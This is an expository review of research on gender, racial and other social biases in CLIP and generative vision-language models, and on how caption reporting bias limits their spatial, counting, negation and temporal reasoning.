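*Vision-Language Models Suppress Female Representations Under Ambiguous Input* (Marin-Llobet, Henniger and Banaji, 2026) applies the same measure of gender bias to the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen2-VL-7B, a generative model. Instruction tuning trains a model to follow requests. The test images show people at work whose gender isn't visible.

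Three of four instruction-tuned models almost always avoided mentioning gender when describing these images. When required to guess, all four called hairdressers male in 88% to 97% of images, although 92% of hairdressers in the United States are women. The guesses were also mostly male for most other occupations.

Marin-Llobet and colleagues measured gender bias inside the models by mapping each image patch's vector into the model's word-vector space and finding the 20 nearest words in a balanced list of gendered terms. If 14 are female and 6 are male, the patch scores $(14-6)/20 = 0.4$. They averaged the strongest patch scores and repeated this at each layer.

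In the instruction-tuned Qwen2-VL, images of nurses and florists had a female association in the middle layers that weakened towards the final layers, while male associations persisted. The base model had the same pattern, but the female association weakened less. Marin-Llobet and colleagues therefore conclude that pretraining established the asymmetry and later training amplified it.

This is more direct evidence of persistence than the LXMERT experiment because it uses the same measure before and after fine-tuning. However, it covers only one pair of models, with 25 images per occupation, and compares internal vectors rather than the two versions' answers. The decline in the last layers also can't fully explain the male guesses, since the final vectors at the image positions no longer affect the answer. An intervention in the middle of the instruction-tuned network is more convincing, because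 removing a gender direction from the image vectors at layer 16 reduced female guesses for nurses from 65% to 30%.

It is less clear which part of pretraining is responsible. When the prompt contained only the name of an occupation, female associations grew in the last layers, so Marin-Llobet and colleagues attribute the asymmetry to the vision encoder. Images also mattered in *Melange* (Rezaei, Asgary and Jalili Sabet, 2026), where replacing text with images in matched tests of social bias lowered the fairness scores of 23 open models by 0.291 on average. But *Mechanism-Level Evaluation for Vision-Language Models* (2026) replaced activations in different layers and found that the vision layers accounted for only about 30% of the gender effect in LLaVA-1.5 and 44% to 48% in LLaVA-NeXT-7B.

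Bias can be tracked more closely in text models because some developers release checkpoints from throughout training. In *Tracing LLM Bias across Training*, Yahia, Zhou and colleagues (2026) tested over 780 checkpoints by comparing the probabilities of stereotyped sentences and their opposites. In the 1-billion-parameter OLMo 2, most of the bias appeared in the first 7% of pretraining, and the overall score stayed fairly stable through instruction tuning and later stages. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) used a different measure on Olmo-3-7B and found that bias was less stable. Instruction tuning roughly doubled the share of biased results to 35.8%, and two later stages raised it to 51.5%. One component, which the paper calls deep bias, stayed close to its pretrained level.

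Yahia and colleagues also compared ten pretraining seeds of a smaller model. The overall bias scores had standard deviations of about one percentage point, but scores for bias about physical appearance differed by up to 19 points. A single pretraining run could therefore give a misleading score for one type of bias even when the overall score is reliable.

*Gender Bias in Vision-Language In-Context Learning* (2026) found that measured gender bias in current vision-language models also varied across datasets and tasks. Adding examples of only men or only women to the prompt generally shifted errors in favour of the gender shown, whichever gender the model had favoured before, without changing the model's weights.

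## Statistical links between web datasets and bias in CLIP models

Cabello and colleagues could study only a few models, partly because each pretraining run is expensive. CLIP models are easier to compare in large numbers, since companies and research groups have released well over a hundred. People also often use these models without fine-tuning, to rank images or texts by cosine similarity. In that case, no later dataset can hide or replace an association the model learned in pretraining.

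*Intrinsic Bias is Predicted by Pretraining Data and Correlates with Downstream Performance* (Ghate, Slaughter et al., 2025) examines 131 CLIP models, spanning 26 pretraining datasets and 55 architectures, to find which pretraining choices best predict bias.

### Embedding association tests

They gave each model 26 embedding association tests, the kind that Ross and colleagues had adapted for VisualBERT and ViLBERT, with pleasant and unpleasant words or images as the attributes. For a single image or text $w$, with pleasant items $A$ and unpleasant items $B$, the score is

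$$s(w,A,B) = \operatorname{mean}_{a \in A}\cos(w,a) - \operatorname{mean}_{b \in B}\cos(w,b)$$

The effect size compares the scores of groups $X$ and $Y$:

$$d = \frac{\operatorname{mean}_{x \in X} s(x,A,B) - \operatorname{mean}_{y \in Y} s(y,A,B)}{\operatorname{std}_{w \in X \cup Y}\, s(w,A,B)}$$

Suppose a picture of a rose has an average similarity of 0.26 to the pleasant words and 0.16 to the unpleasant ones, so it scores 0.10. A tulip scores 0.06, a wasp −0.02 and a beetle 0.02. The flowers average 0.08 and the insects 0. The standard deviation of the four scores is 0.052, so the effect size is about 1.55.

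If all four scores were ten times smaller, the effect size would still be 1.55, because it measures how far apart a model places the groups relative to the variation among individual items. A more accurate model may therefore get a larger effect size simply because its vectors are less noisy.

The tests cover race, gender and age, and also compare flowers with insects and musical instruments with weapons. A positive effect size means that the model's associations match a preference documented in people, who tend to associate flowers, instruments, women, European Americans and the young with pleasantness. Of the 3,406 effect sizes, 79% were positive. The two tests that don't involve people had the largest average effect sizes, above 1.

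The results for social groups depended on whether the test used images, text or both. Models linked older people with pleasantness in image-only tests but favoured the young in text-only tests. Ghate and colleagues suggest that the text tests represent older people with rare names, which the models may have learned poorly. The average race effect was also opposite to the human preference when the groups were images and the attributes were words. A single bias score for a CLIP model can therefore average over results that point in different directions.

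### Dataset choice and the regression

Ghate and colleagues then fitted a mixed-effects regression to all the effect sizes:

$$d_{ij} = \beta_0 + \beta_1 \log p + \beta_2\,\text{arch} + \beta_3\,\text{data} + \beta_4 \log n + u_{0j} + u_{1j}\log p + u_{2j}\log n + \epsilon_{ij}$$

Here $p$ is the number of parameters, $n$ is the size of the dataset, and $j$ is a group of similar tests, such as the race tests that use only images. The $\beta$ terms are the same for all tests. The $u$ terms let each group of tests have its own average and response to model and dataset size.

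The choice of dataset had a statistically significant effect, but architecture, parameter count and dataset size did not. The coefficients below are relative to Conceptual 12M (CC12M), a set of 12 million image-text pairs whose creators replaced people's names with a generic token. Ghate and colleagues chose it as the reference because they expected it to produce the least bias.

| Dataset family | How its creators selected the pairs | Coefficient |
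|---|---|---|
| DFN | A neural network trained to recognise good pairs, applied to CommonPool | 0.608 |
| CommonPool | Web crawl without duplicates and unsafe images | 0.399 |
| Merged-2B | A combination of public datasets | 0.396 |
| WebLI | Web pairs in over 100 languages | 0.387 |
| DataComp | CommonPool pairs that passed further quality filters | 0.360 |
| OpenAI's dataset | Text containing listed words, with a cap for each word | 0.351 |
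| LAION | Pairs that CLIP judged similar | 0.333 |
| MetaCLIP | Web pairs balanced across a list of concepts | 0.314 |

The regression predicts an effect size 0.608 higher for a model trained on DFN than for a similar one trained on CC12M. That is a large difference, since the standard deviation of all the effect sizes was about 0.77.

However, the regression is hard to interpret as a measure of social bias. Eight of the 26 tests involve no people, and the regression keeps the sign of the effect size, so a change from −0.4 to 0 counts as an increase in bias even though the association has disappeared. It also treats the 3,406 scores as separate observations, although each model contributes 26 of them and many models share a dataset, so the coefficients are probably less certain than their significance levels suggest.

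### Filtering for accuracy

Ghate and colleagues conclude that filters designed to improve performance tend to be associated with more bias. DFN and DataComp are both filtered from CommonPool, but only DFN fits this pattern. DFN's coefficient is 0.209 higher than CommonPool's, while DataComp's is 0.039 lower, so the result is better evidence about DFN than about filtering in general.

The link between bias and performance is also weaker for social groups than for flowers and weapons. Ghate and colleagues correlated effect sizes with accuracy on 35 image classification and retrieval tasks. For the tests without people, the correlations ranged from 0.44 to 0.82. For race, the only significant correlation was 0.35, in image-only tests. For gender, two correlations were negative (−0.51 and −0.27), meaning more accurate models tended to associate men more strongly with pleasantness. Better models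 evidently separate pleasant from unpleasant things more cleanly, but they aren't consistently more biased about social groups.

Filters could still plausibly add bias. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* cites an audit which found that CLIP-based filters exclude data related to marginalised groups at higher rates. Wang and colleagues' experiment is stronger evidence because it changed only the filter. They kept the corpora equally large, and cultural diversity fell after filtering.

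DFN looks better on a different measure of bias, worst-group accuracy, which is a model's accuracy on the group it handles worst. Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos (2026) tested 194 OpenCLIP models on this measure in *Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias*. In the CelebA test, models judge whether a celebrity has blond hair, and the worst group is usually blond men, because most blond people in the dataset are women. In UrbanCars, models classify cars pasted into misleading scenes, such as a pickup truck on a city street.

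| Dataset | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA, worst group | UrbanCars, worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFN-5B | 83.4% | 86.2% | 77.0% |
| DFN-2B | 79.9% | 73.3% | 62.8% |
| DataComp-1B | 77.3% | 81.1% | 62.0% |
| CommonPool-1B | 54.0% | 52.7% | 62.0% |
| LAION-2B | 71.8% | 76.0% | 62.2% |
| MetaCLIP-400M | 69.1% | 74.7% | 47.5% |

Models trained on DFN-5B had the best average on CelebA. This is consistent with Ghate and colleagues' findings, because a model can recognise blond hair equally well in men and women and still place one group closer to unpleasant words. However, Ghate and colleagues had to combine the two DFN datasets into one family to get their regression to converge, even though the datasets differ by 13 points on CelebA and 14 on UrbanCars.

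Sarridis and colleagues attribute gains of up to 25 points on UrbanCars to curation alone. They compare models trained on DFNDR-2B, a successor to DFN, with models trained on a web corpus of similar size that they describe as unfiltered, but the models also have different architectures. Models trained on DataComp-1B and CommonPool-1B, which come from the same source, have identical averages on UrbanCars and very different ones on CelebA, so the benefit of filtering seems to depend on the test.

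### What comparisons of released models can show

In released models, the dataset, filter, architecture and laboratory often vary together. Google trained the SigLIP models on its own dataset, WebLI, and the EVA models in OpenCLIP were trained on Merged-2B. In Sarridis and colleagues' results, the averages for the PE architecture and the MetaCLIP-5.4B dataset are identical to the last decimal on all three benchmarks, evidently because both cover the same five models. No regression can separate the effects of architecture, data and the rest of the developer's training recipe on those models' behaviour.

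In a simple hypothetical case, laboratory 1 trains ten models on dataset A, with an average effect size of 0.3, and laboratory 2 trains ten on dataset B, with an average of 0.7. The dataset predicts the effect size well, but so do the laboratory and any training setting that only one laboratory uses. Another hundred models with the same pairing of laboratory and dataset would make the averages more precise but would not separate these explanations. A model from laboratory 1 trained on dataset B would help to separate them.

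The correlation is still useful to someone choosing among existing models, who only needs to predict bias, not explain it. It can also be evidence against an explanation. For example, if architecture had a large and consistent effect on bias, that effect should be visible among models trained on the same dataset.

Sarridis and colleagues found 11 such matched groups in which only model size changed. Increasing model size raised ImageNet accuracy in 25 of 26 comparisons, but UrbanCars accuracy rose in 12 and fell in 13. For SigLIP 2 at one image resolution, worst-group accuracy was 82.4% for the smallest model, 34.4% for the next and 50.4% for the largest. All three were trained on WebLI, so the dataset alone doesn't determine the result. Some of this variation may come from the random seed, but this is hard to check because developers rarely release versions of the same model trained with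 different seeds.

### Dataset size and composition

In *Data Matters Most*, Al Sahili, Patras and Purver (2025) compared a small set of models, OpenAI's CLIP and OpenCLIP models trained on LAION, to separate the effects of encoder size, dataset size and dataset source. They matched each portrait to the closest text in a list and recorded how often that text was a crime-related label or a negative character trait. They calculated skew as the relative gap between groups. For example, if a model gives crime labels to 12% of Black men and 8% of White men, the skew is $(0.12-0.08)/0.08 = 0.5$.

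The table gives the average skew over three tests, calculated from their results for each model. FairFace contains cropped images of faces, and PATA shows people in scenes. ViT-L/14 is a larger image encoder than ViT-B/32.

| Encoder | Training data | Gender skew: FairFace, PATA | Race skew: FairFace, PATA |
|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32 | OpenAI, 400 million pairs | 0.46, 0.48 | 0.87, 1.31 |
| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 400 million | 0.32, 0.75 | 0.70, 0.33 |
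| ViT-B/32 | LAION, 2 billion | 0.50, 0.71 | 0.52, 0.61 |
| ViT-L/14 | OpenAI, 400 million | 0.19, 0.14 | 1.90, 0.68 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 400 million | 1.12, 1.14 | 1.10, 0.87 |
| ViT-L/14 | LAION, 2 billion | 1.21, 0.57 | 1.53, 1.66 |

When trained on 400 million pairs, the LAION models had more gender skew than OpenAI's in three of four comparisons and less race skew in three of four. The paper's abstract instead reports that LAION improves gender fairness and increases racial skew, although the results section matches the table on gender.

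Going from 400 million to 2 billion LAION pairs increased skew in five of the eight comparisons in the table and reduced it in three, although Al Sahili and colleagues also conclude that more LAION data makes bias worse throughout. The largest changes were for the larger encoder on PATA, where race skew rose by 0.80 and gender skew fell by 0.57.

Their main claim, that the source of the data matters most, is plausible, but these comparisons don't establish it. Changing the encoder altered skew by similar amounts, and OpenAI and the OpenCLIP developers may have trained their models differently in other ways. The measure is also unstable when a label is rare. A gap of 2 percentage points gives a skew of 1 when the rates are 2% and 4%, but only 0.05 when they are 40% and 42%. The larger LAION models gave crime labels to only 3% of FairFace portraits, and the crime test accounts for more than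 half of the total skew in 21 of the table's 24 averages.

Other studies find that dataset size affects some biases. *On Hate Scaling Laws For Data-Swamps* (2023) reports more hateful text in LAION's dataset of 2 billion pairs than in its dataset of 400 million. *Dataset Scale and Societal Consistency Mediate Facial Impression Bias in Vision-Language AI* covers 43 CLIP models and found that only those trained on the largest dataset resembled humans in their impressions of traits that can't be seen in a face, such as trustworthiness. Ghate and colleagues found no effect of size, but they averaged over many kinds of association, so they could have missed an effect limited to subtle ones. A larger crawl can also differ from a smaller one in composition as well as size.

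### Counting people in LAION-400M

Unlike these comparisons, *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (Girrbach, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) examines the contents of a pretraining dataset directly, labelling the people in almost all of it. The team recovered 376 million of LAION-400M's image-text pairs and ran a detector that drew a box around each person. After they discarded boxes too small to judge, about 200 million boxes remained, in 108 million images.

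Girrbach and colleagues used three vision-language models to label perceived gender in a sample of 3 million boxes. They selected 100,000 examples, mostly ones on which all three models agreed, to train a classifier, which then labelled the full dataset. They trained a separate classifier for perceived race or ethnicity in much the same way.

Men appeared in 42% of the boxes and women in 35%. Among images whose captions contained one of 63 crime-related words, men's share was 57% higher than in the dataset as a whole. The share labelled Middle Eastern was 206% higher and the share labelled Black was 51% higher, while the shares labelled White and East Asian were 22% lower. A model trained on these image-caption pairs could learn to associate crime with certain groups even if no caption mentioned gender or race.

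To test how well such counts predict a model's bias, Girrbach and colleagues chose about 2,600 words for roles, occupations and traits, each of which appeared at least 100 times in the captions. For each word $c$, they took the images that showed only women or only men and calculated the women's share, $f(c)$. They then measured the model's bias $d(c)$ as the difference between the word's average similarity to pictures of women and to pictures of men, divided by the standard deviation of the similarities. A straight line predicts one from the other:

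$$\hat d(c) = a + b\,f(c), \qquad R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_c \big(d(c)-\hat d(c)\big)^2}{\sum_c \big(d(c)-\bar d\big)^2}$$

For one CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, $R^2$ was 0.57, 0.64 or 0.71, depending on the pictures of men and women used. The results were similar across 12 CLIP models. For two versions of Stable Diffusion, an image generator, $R^2$ was 0.64 and 0.63, based on the share of women in 100 generated pictures per word.

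### What the line explains and what it leaves over

Girrbach and colleagues describe this as predicting 60% to 70% of gender bias. The percentage is the share of the differences between words that the line accounts for. It doesn't show that the data caused 60% to 70% of the total bias, or that the model reproduced the bias in the data without amplifying it.

Suppose women make up 20%, 50% and 80% of the people pictured with three words. One model gives the words bias scores of −0.6, 0 and 0.6, where negative means closer to men. Another gives them −2.2, −1 and 0.2. A straight line fits each model's scores perfectly, so both have an $R^2$ of 1. The slope and intercept, but not $R^2$, show that the second model responds twice as strongly to the imbalance and leans towards men even when the data are balanced.

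Some of the unexplained variation may come from indirect links. A word that rarely appears with pictures of people can still acquire a gender association from other words that often accompany it. Nonlinear relationships explain little of it, since more flexible formulas raised $R^2$ by only one to three percentage points. How a developer samples the data and trains the model could also matter. Part of the remainder is probably measurement error, because changing only the test pictures moved $R^2$ by 14 points.

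A good fit also doesn't prove that the model learned its associations from these particular counts. Many English web datasets probably connect nurses with women and sailors with men, so counts from LAION-400M might predict bias in a model trained on something else. Stable Diffusion is a partial example. It was trained on subsets of the larger LAION-5B, yet the LAION-400M counts predicted its bias about as well as they predicted CLIP's. A useful control would be to use LAION counts to predict the bias of OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on different data. If the fit were just as good, it would be little evidence that a model's bias comes from its specific dataset.

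### Errors in the labels

Random mistakes in the gender labels would do less damage to the fit than one might expect. If the classifier swaps men and women at a constant rate $e$, the observed share of women is

$$f_{\text{obs}}(c) = e + (1-2e)\,f(c)$$

With an error rate of 5%, a true share of 90% is measured as 86%. Errors move every share towards 50%, and the measured share is a linear function of the true one. They therefore change the slope of the fit but not $R^2$, apart from sampling noise.

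Errors that follow stereotypes are more serious. Girrbach and colleagues noticed that their classifier sometimes inferred gender from context, especially clothing, when the person was hardly visible. If it labels a distant figure in a hard hat as male, it exaggerates the link between builders and men. The classifier is a fine-tuned SigLIP model, which is similar to CLIP, so it may share such stereotypes with CLIP. Shared errors could make the data appear to predict model bias better than they do. The effect is probably limited, because the classifier was 97% accurate on its own test set, and a comparison with human labels found no confusion between men and women.

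Race and ethnicity are much harder to label. Two people labelled 648 images, and their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.654. Kappa subtracts the agreement expected by chance:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance. If the seven groups and "unclear" were all equally common, $p_e$ would be 12.5%, and a kappa of 0.654 would mean that the two people agreed on about 70% of images. The classifier's average kappa with them was almost as high, at 0.638. It therefore labels people about as consistently as another human would, but there is no reliable standard for judging whether its labels are correct.

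This uncertainty affects the figures on race and crime, but not the linear fit, which uses only gender. If the classifier confuses two groups at random, the reported disparity between them is smaller than the true one. But the classifier could also exaggerate a disparity. Girrbach and colleagues found its training images by searching captions for countries and related terms, so it may have learned to use dress or setting as a clue to race. They also tried to predict racial bias in models from the dataset, but the results were inconclusive because too few of the words appeared with people who were not White.

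### From association to search results

An association between vectors matters to users only if it changes what a model does. *Biases Propagate in Encoder-based Vision-Language Models* tested whether it does in two sizes of CLIP and in BLIP-2, which also has an image encoder. The test used portraits from the Chicago Face Database and a list of 20,000 words that people had rated for pleasantness.

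For each portrait, the researchers calculated an association score from the 25 most pleasant and 25 most unpleasant words. They also had the model retrieve the 500 sentences closest to the portrait, each containing a word from the full list, and averaged the ratings of those words. The two measures have a high rank correlation if the model retrieves the most negative words for the portraits with the most negative association scores.

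Across 114 analyses of this kind, which also covered searches for images and associations with group names, the average correlation was 0.83. Of these, 42 were baseline checks, such as whether pleasant pictures retrieve pleasant words. The other 72 concerned social groups and came from four experiments, whose average correlations ranged from 0.78 to 0.91. The larger CLIP model generally had higher correlations than the smaller one.

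High correlations are expected because the association score and the search results both come from the same cosine similarities. The researchers anticipate this objection and reply that the correlation varied in strength by group. For example, when BLIP-2 retrieved portraits matching a group's name, the correlation was 0.86 for Black women and 0.53 for White women. This shows that the link isn't automatic, although the example comes from one of the baseline checks.

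The correlations also compare individual portraits or texts within one group and one model. They show that a portrait's association score predicts its search results, but not that a more biased model will return more biased results.

### Why the link weakens after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning studies come closer to making that comparison between models, and they have found much weaker links. In *From Global to Local*, Ramos, Hirota and colleagues (2025) chose ten CLIP models with similar accuracy but different levels of bias. They connected each to the same language model, froze both, and trained only a small network between them to answer questions and write captions. None of the 28 correlations between bias before and after this training was statistically significant. The strongest was 0.61 (p = 0.06).

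This agrees with Cabello and colleagues' finding that bias amplification before fine-tuning is independent of bias amplification after it. But with ten models, a rank correlation must reach about 0.65 to be significant, so a moderate link could easily go undetected. The bias scores are also unstable. In Ramos and colleagues' tests, the model with the fourth-lowest gender bias overall had the highest bias on pictures of guitars.

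A simple model shows how pretraining can contribute a lot of bias without producing a high correlation. Let $b_k$ be the bias of pretrained model $k$, $a$ the fraction that survives, $g$ the bias that the shared training data add to every model, and $\epsilon_k$ random variation:

$$o_k = a\,b_k + g + \epsilon_k, \qquad \operatorname{corr}(b,o) = \frac{a\,\sigma_b}{\sqrt{a^2\sigma_b^2 + \sigma_\epsilon^2}}$$

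Suppose the pretrained models have an average bias of 1.0 with a standard deviation of 0.1. In direct use, all of the bias carries over ($a = 1$) and the noise is small ($\sigma_\epsilon = 0.05$), so the correlation is 0.89. After further training, half of the bias remains and the noise rises to 0.1. The correlation falls to 0.45, which a study of ten models would probably not detect, yet pretraining still contributes 0.5 to the average model's bias. The correlation measures only whether differences between models persist, so it misses any bias that all of them share.

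Fine-tuning can also weaken the link by changing how the model uses its vectors. A direct search ranks results by the similarities that pretraining produced. In Ramos and colleagues' system, a new network transforms the image vectors, and a language model with its own biases writes the answer. They argue that adapting different CLIP models to the same language model makes the CLIP models converge. The average similarity between their vector spaces rose from 0.940 before training to 0.994 afterwards.

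This evidence for convergence is weaker than the figures make it appear. To compare two models, Ramos and colleagues listed each model's similarity score for every pair of images and took the cosine similarity of the two lists. Suppose one model gives two pairs of images similarities of 0.90 and 0.92, and another gives them 0.92 and 0.90. The models rank the pairs in opposite order, but the cosine similarity of their lists is 0.9998. If training made all the images more similar in every model, the score would rise even if the models did not converge on the same associations. Correlating the lists would be a better test because it subtracts each list's average.

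*CLIP the Bias* (2024) rebalanced the data directly, which avoids the confounding in comparisons of released models. It distinguishes representation bias, such as a model's general preference for one gender, from association bias, such as a link between a gender and an occupation. Fine-tuning on balanced data was effective against representation bias but less so against association bias.

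## What captions leave out and the skills that suffer

Girrbach and colleagues could predict part of a model's gender bias from the words that accompany pictures of men and women. Captions also shape a model through what they omit. Someone who photographs their dog asleep on a couch with a cat to its left might post the picture as "Lazy Sunday", and a paid annotator might write "A dog and a cat on a couch". Hardly anyone would write "The cat is to the left of the dog", "There are exactly two animals", "The dog is not standing" or "The dog has yet to wake up". All four are true, but the picture makes them so obvious that there is little reason to say them. Reporting bias is this gap between what is true of a scene and what people bother to say about it.

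The idea of reporting bias comes from research on text. In *Reporting Bias and Knowledge Acquisition*, Gordon and Van Durme (2013) found that "murdered" appeared about four times as often as "breathed" in a trillion words of web text. They explained such distortions partly by Paul Grice's maxim of quantity, the principle that speakers should be as informative as necessary and no more.

Misra, Zitnick and colleagues (2015), in *Seeing through the Human Reporting Bias*, applied the idea to images. People call a yellow scooter yellow, for instance, but seldom say so of bananas. For an image $I$, let $z$ be 1 if a concept is visible and $y$ be 1 if the caption mentions it. Then

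$$P(y=1 \mid I) = \sum_{z \in \{0,1\}} P(y=1 \mid z, I)\,P(z \mid I)$$

If a bicycle is visible with probability 0.96 and people mention half of the bicycles they see, a classifier trained on captions learns to output 0.48, even though the bicycle is almost certainly there. In COCO, the most under-reported object appeared in captions about half as often as in the photographs.

### Why the usual losses pass over what captions omit

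Suppose two photographs, $v$ and $v'$, differ only in whether the cat is to the left or right of the dog. If people caption both in the same way, then $P(w \mid v) = P(w \mid v')$ for every caption $w$. Masked language modelling trains a model to match these probabilities, so even an ideal model would make the same predictions for both photographs. Contrastive training has the same problem, because its ideal similarity score is $\log\big(P(w \mid v)/P(w)\big)$ plus a constant, which is also the same for both. Under either objective, more captions of the same kind would not teach a model to distinguish the photographs.

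If captions occasionally mention which side the cat is on, they give the model only a weak training signal for learning it. Suppose one caption in 1,000 contains "left" or "right" and training masks 15% of words. The model then predicts one of these words about once every 6,700 captions, and information about the cat's position lowers the loss by at most 1 bit each time.

As with image-text matching, a contrastive model can usually pair "A cat to the left of a dog" with its photograph just by recognising the objects. The word "left" matters only if the same batch also includes a picture of a cat to the right of a dog.

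This bias is asymmetric because the photograph shows the cat's position even when the caption omits it, while most of what a caption states is visible in the photograph. A text encoder can represent everything in the caption, but an image encoder has to predict which of many visible facts the caption will mention.

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, tested this explanation with images of handwritten digits that varied in properties such as colour, size and thickness. They trained five contrastive models, each with captions that always named one chosen property and only sometimes named the others. Every model became biased towards the property its captions always named, meaning that this property had the most influence on the model's similarity scores. The bias was stronger in the image encoder than in the text encoder. In another experiment, they added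 more properties to the captions without changing the images. The bias towards the digit itself shrank and accuracy rose, so the missing text must have caused at least part of the problem.

Their work also shows why raw word counts can mislead. In LAION-2B, words for attributes are more common than words for objects, yet models trained on web data tend to favour objects. Schrodi and colleagues argue that this bias depends on how often people mention something when it is in the picture. "Zebra" may be a rarer word than "left", but most people who photograph a zebra mention it, whereas people could use "left" to describe almost any picture of two objects and usually don't.

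### Searching the training data for four skills

In *Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics*, Kamath, Hessel and colleagues (2026) examined four skills that they expected reporting bias to affect: spatial relations, counting, negation and temporal reasoning. They searched LAION-2B, COCO and the training data of two generative models, LLaVA-1.5 and Molmo. Their keywords were "on top of", "under", "left of" and "right of" for spatial relations, the numbers from two to ten for counting, "not" and "n't" for negation, and "before" and "after" for temporal reasoning.

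A text can contain a keyword without expressing the skill, as with "under" in "jeans under $25". For each skill and corpus, Kamath and colleagues read 100 matches and checked whether the text expressed the skill and the image showed what the text described. They then multiplied the share of valid matches by the share of texts with a keyword to get the estimates below. Each cell lists the keyword share, then the estimated true share.

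| Skill | LAION-2B | COCO | LLaVA-1.5 data | Molmo data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 0.3%, 0.1% | 3.7%, 3.7% | 5.8%, 4.7% | 3.3%, 2.2% |
| Counting | 8.8%, 1.7% | 10.8%, 10.4% | 12.4%, 6.0% | 28.8%, 16.8% |
| Negation | 0.8%, 0.1% | 0.2%, 0.1% | 5.2%, 1.4% | 6.0%, 3.2% |
| Temporal reasoning | 0.9%, 0.2% | 0.2%, 0.1% | 1.7%, 0.6% | 2.9%, 0.3% |

By comparison, the word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of LAION's captions. The LLaVA figures fall partly because GPT-4 wrote much of that data and often got counts and positions wrong.

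The estimates depend on a narrow list of keywords. The list omits "no", "without" and "behind". It also omits "on", because web captions mostly use it in phrases such as "on sale". "A dog is asleep on a couch" doesn't count as spatial, so the figure for COCO is probably much too low. The result for negation has some independent support. *Know-Thy-Not* (2026) cites a finding that only 0.7% of LAION-400M's captions contain any negation word, and *Know "No" Better* (2025) reports that such captions often don't match their images.

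If 0.1% of LAION-2B's captions were valid spatial captions, it would contain about 2 million of them, over three times as many captions as COCO has in total. Spatial captions are therefore scarce only relative to the rest of the corpus. This fits the argument that a model can reduce its loss much faster by learning other things.

### Scores on the four skills

Kamath and colleagues tested each skill with captions or questions about single images:

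- **Spatial relations:** 412 photographs of two household objects from the What'sUp benchmark, with "on", "under", "left of" and "right of" as the options.
- **Counting:** 507 images from CountBench, each with two to ten objects of one kind.
- **Negation:** 800 cropped objects with four captions of the form "a photo of a [object] that is not [attribute]", only one of them true.
- **Temporal reasoning:** 200 images that show a moment either before or after an event.

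People scored 100% on all four. The table gives accuracy for a selection of the models.

| Model | Spatial | Counting | Negation | Temporal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP ViT-B/32, trained on LAION | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
| CLIP ViT-H/14, trained on LAION | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5-7B | 37.6% | 47.3% | 33.4% | 72.5% |
| LLaVA-1.5-13B | 61.7% | 48.9% | 28.4% | 74.5% |
| Molmo 7B-D | 87.6% | 83.8% | 41.3% | 80.5% |
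| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |
| Random guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |

CLIP scores far below chance on negation because it ignores the word "not". For a cup that is red, shiny and round but not wooden, the correct option is "not wooden", but CLIP tends to score the other three options, "not red", "not shiny" and "not round", higher because they mention attributes the cup has. Its accuracy on negation was close to 100% minus its accuracy at recognising the attributes themselves.

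Kamath and colleagues point out that scores tend to rise with the amount of relevant training text. Relative to chance, CLIP did best on counting, which appears in LAION more often than the other three skills, although the images used to test counting also came from LAION. Molmo's training data contain far more counting than LLaVA's, and Molmo counts much better than LLaVA.

Frequency is a weaker explanation for the differences between skills. Molmo's data contain about ten times as much negation as temporal language, yet Molmo gets 61% of the way from chance to a perfect score on the temporal test and only 22% on the negation test. A model may be able to tell "before" from "after" by recognising the objects and actions involved, but "not" reverses the meaning of whatever the model recognises.

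### What the scaling fits can predict

To find out whether scale would close the gap, Kamath and colleagues tested 32 OpenCLIP models. These differed in size, in the number of training examples processed (3, 13 or 34 billion) and in whether those came from 80 million, 400 million or 2 billion LAION pairs. They plotted error against computation with both axes logarithmic, where a straight line corresponds to a power law:

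$$E(C) = a\,C^{-b}$$

Here $E$ is the error rate, $C$ the computation, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. Error did not fall with more computation on spatial relations, where the line fitted poorly, or on temporal reasoning. On negation, it fell very slightly and stayed around 87%. Counting improved, but Kamath and colleagues estimate that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

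A target of zero error makes the forecast bleaker than necessary, because a power law never reaches zero at any finite scale. Estimating the computation a model needs to reach, say, 10% error would be more informative. For three of the skills, the forecast would hardly change, since their lines are almost flat.

The fits also cover only contrastive models trained on LAION, so the larger corpora had much the same mixture of captions as the smaller ones. Outside that family, larger models sometimes did better. LLaVA-1.5 scored 24 points higher on spatial relations with 13 billion parameters than with 7 billion, but showed little or no gain on the other skills.

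Kamath and colleagues also tested a CLIP model whose training data included captions translated into English from other languages. This model did worse than the ordinary one on every skill except negation, and they conclude that speakers of all languages omit the same things. But a low score doesn't show what speakers omit. Searching the translated captions for examples of the four skills would test that directly.

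### Asking people to say more

If captions lack these statements because people see no reason to make them, giving people a reason should help. Kamath and colleagues had crowdworkers caption the same 100 COCO photographs under four sets of instructions. Three sets came from COCO, LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo, the caption collection used for Molmo. The researchers wrote the fourth, which asked for all four skills. Every caption needed at least eight words. The table shows how many captions out of 100 expressed each skill.

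| Skill | COCO instructions | LLaVA-1.5 instructions | PixMo instructions | Kamath and colleagues' instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spatial relations | 8 | 17 | 21 | 14 |
| Counting | 23 | 38 | 43 | 39 |
| Negation | 2 | 3 | 12 | 52 |
| Temporal reasoning | 2 | 0 | 1 | 44 |

The LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo instructions call for object counts and positions, and people included more of both. Only the new instructions produced much negation or temporal language. Their effect on spatial language is uncertain because the rise from 8 to 14 captions could be due to chance.

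When crowdworkers following COCO's instructions had to write at least 50 words per caption, the shares of spatial and counting statements roughly doubled, but none of the 50 captions contained negation or temporal reasoning.

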